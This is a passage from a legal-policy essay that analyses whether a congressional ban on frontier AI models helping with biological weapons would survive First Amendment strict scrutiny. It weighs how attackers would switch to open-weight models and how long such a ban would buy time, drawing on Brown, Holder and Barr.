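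Price would discourage few people. In its hacking tests, UK AISI estimated that a long run cost about $85 with two closed Claude models, $46 with one open-weight model and just over $1 with another. Running a very large model privately takes expensive hardware, but people can instead use a company that hosts open-weight models.

The starting figure of 5 percent should also reflect the safeguards that developers would keep without the ban. If those safeguards lower the success rate to 3 percent, and the rate with the alternative is 2 percent, the ban prevents one success rather than three when everyone switches.

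### Whether delay is enough

The alternative will also improve. Suppose the 100 attempts are spread evenly over a year and everyone switches to the best alternative, which gives a 2 percent chance of success until an open-weight model matches the regulated one. If that takes four months, about 33 attempts happen before then, and the ban prevents one success. If it takes eight months, the ban prevents two. Once the open-weight model catches up, the ban prevents no further successes.

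That is the benefit of restricting one model. A ban that also covers later frontier models keeps working for as long as they stay ahead of open-weight models. If the next frontier model would raise the success rate to 7 percent while open-weight models give 5 percent, the ban prevents the extra two-point increase for a few more months, but it can't bring the rate back down to 2 percent.

A patient attacker might wait for the open-weight model. The ban would then delay the attack, which would help only if something changed in the meantime, such as the police catching the attacker or the government improving its defenses. UK AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models in hacking "preparation time", because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. That works well for software, which a company can sometimes repair in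 days. A lag of four to eight months is a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine, though it might be enough to make DNA suppliers screen their orders.

No Supreme Court decision seems to settle whether delay alone can justify restricting speech. Judge Warren thought delay mattered in the hydrogen bomb case, but his opinion has little authority. Under *Brown*, the government would probably have to show how it would use the time, and a promise to study the problem would not be very persuasive.

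If the restriction is justified by the delay it causes, it should end when the delay does. Congress could require officials to test open-weight models every few months and lift the ban on any frontier model that open-weight models had matched. Without such a provision, a developer could argue that the law's benefit lasts only months while the restriction on its speech continues for years.

Lawsuits are slow compared with AI development. California passed its video game law in 2005 and lost in the Supreme Court in 2011. Early in a case, the government might defeat a request to block the ban because the regulated model was clearly ahead. By the time of trial, several open-weight models might have caught up. The government would have to keep producing evidence about new models as the case went on.

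### The arguments under strict scrutiny

Nobody would seriously dispute that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest. The government also has better evidence of causation than California had in *Brown*. California relied mostly on correlations, whereas several of the AI studies compared people who had AI with people who didn't. A developer's own safety report may help the government too. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 contributed to its decision to treat the model as more dangerous than earlier ones.

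The government would argue that it was starting with the most capable and convenient models. The ban leaves a developer free to answer every other question, and an exception for vetted scientists could reduce the burden further. If the best alternative gave a 2 percent success rate, the ban would prevent three of every five successful attacks even if every attacker switched to it, which a court could hardly call a marginal improvement. At 4 percent, the ban would prevent one in five, which may still be enough when one success could kill a great many people. The government would also ask for the deference it received in *Holder*, especially on how attackers behave.

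The developer's best reply resembles the problem that California's own expert created for the state in *Brown*. Most of the evidence that AI helps comes from written tests, and open-weight models do very well on such tests. If the tests measure danger well, the ban leaves out models that may be about as dangerous as the ones it covers. If they don't, the government has to rely on laboratory work, and the largest laboratory trial found no significant increase in the number of people who finished. Either way, the government has not shown that frontier models cause a harm that open-weight models don't.

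The government could avoid this problem if a new laboratory trial found that novices succeeded with a frontier model but not with an altered open-weight one. That result would show that AI helps people do physical laboratory work and that the unregulated models do not pose a comparable danger.

The developer would also point out that Congress could have regulated American companies that publish weights or host open-weight models, so Congress's inability to regulate doesn't explain the whole gap. The developer would propose DNA screening as a less restrictive measure. If the government answered that it needs both, it would have to estimate how many more people the ban would stop with screening already in place, which is harder than estimating the effect of the ban alone.

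On the public evidence available in late 2026, the developer would probably win if the court followed *Brown* closely. The government bears the risk of uncertainty, and it lacks the most important evidence, a comparison of how much the developer's model and the open-weight model help. The government could still win if the court deferred to it as the Supreme Court did in *Holder*, or if a new experimental trial showed a large gap between the models. But such a trial could also defeat the government's case by showing that the open-weight model helps just as much.

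### Extending the ban to open weights

Congress might try to fix the gap by regulating more. In 1991 it banned most automated calls to cell phones, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political consultants wanted to make automated calls about candidates and issues, so they sued, arguing that the exemption made the whole ban unconstitutional. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), six justices agreed that the exemption unlawfully favored one kind of speech. But seven justices voted to strike out the exemption and keep the ban. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that although the consultants had won their argument, nobody could speak more freely as a result.

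A frontier developer could win in the same disappointing way if the statute exempted open-weight models in a separate sentence, because a judge could delete that sentence and the ban would then cover everyone. But if the statute applied only to "the largest developers", there would be no exemption to delete. A judge could not add companies to the law, so Congress would have to extend the ban.

The consultants had also argued that the exemption showed Congress no longer cared about privacy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh answered in the lead opinion that Congress still banned a huge number of calls and merely had a second interest, collecting debts. The government could similarly say that it values open research as well as safety. That would help rebut a charge of pretext, but it wouldn't show that the ban would work. Blocking some automated calls or removing some newsracks does a little good even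 if the rest remain, but blocking one source of instructions may do none if the same instructions are available elsewhere.

A broader ban would treat developers more equally, but it would restrict much more speech. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous answers and still answer other questions. A developer that publishes weights can't stop users from removing the model's refusals, so it might have to withhold the whole model, including its help with programming, translation and ordinary science. UK AISI lists what users would lose, such as the ability to run a model privately, adapt it to their needs and study how it works.

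Developers might avoid this problem if they could keep the dangerous knowledge out of a model. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss by cutting several biology datasets roughly in half before training. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did as well on biology as its general ability would predict. More thorough filtering might work better. Until it does, a ban on open-weight models that help with biological weapons could cover most capable open-weight models, which would be seriously overinclusive.

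The extension would also leave a gap, because American law can't recall the copies of models people already have or stop a foreign company from publishing new ones. The extension would mainly keep American developers from making the best freely available model more dangerous, so it would do little if that model was already Chinese.

Congress might require official approval before a developer could publish weights. Mark and Scher classify this as an administrative prior restraint and think courts would probably allow it if the procedure protected developers well enough. They also doubt that agencies could make rules fast enough to keep up with AI, which matters when the advantage may last only a few months.

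Coenen (2017), in *More Restrictive Alternatives*, distinguishes two ways a challenger can argue that Congress's failure to pass the broader law should count against the narrow one. The equality argument is that the government could achieve its purpose without discriminating between speakers or messages. The sincerity argument is that a government that really cared about its stated purpose would have passed the broader law.

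Coenen describes four defenses for a government that chose the narrower law. Each has a version here:

- The broader law would add little benefit, because so many copies of open-weight models already exist.
- It would cost too much to administer, since officials can't inspect private computers.
- It would undermine the government's own purpose, for example by depriving safety researchers of models to study.
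- Leniency serves other interests, such as scientific research and competition.

The government takes a risk if it defends the ban by arguing that more regulation would add little benefit. If banning new open-weight models would be pointless because existing copies already give attackers what they need, then banning the same help from frontier models is pointless too. The defense works only if frontier models are much more capable than those copies. It is safer for the government to argue that other interests justify the ban's limits, although this concedes that Congress considers some things more important than blocking every way to get a weapon.

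The government might also say that the First Amendment prevents it from restricting open weights. According to Coenen, an unconstitutional alternative can never support the equality argument, because the government isn't free to adopt it. But such an alternative can sometimes support the sincerity argument. Neither point would justify a ban that prevents no attacks.

Congress could extend the ban more narrowly, to American companies that host open-weight models for paying customers. These companies control the service, so they could block dangerous answers without withholding the whole model, and people could still download the weights. An attacker would have to run a large model privately or find a foreign host. In the example above, that might increase the number who give up from 40 to 60. If the open-weight model were as good as the regulated one, the ban would prevent three successes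 instead of two.
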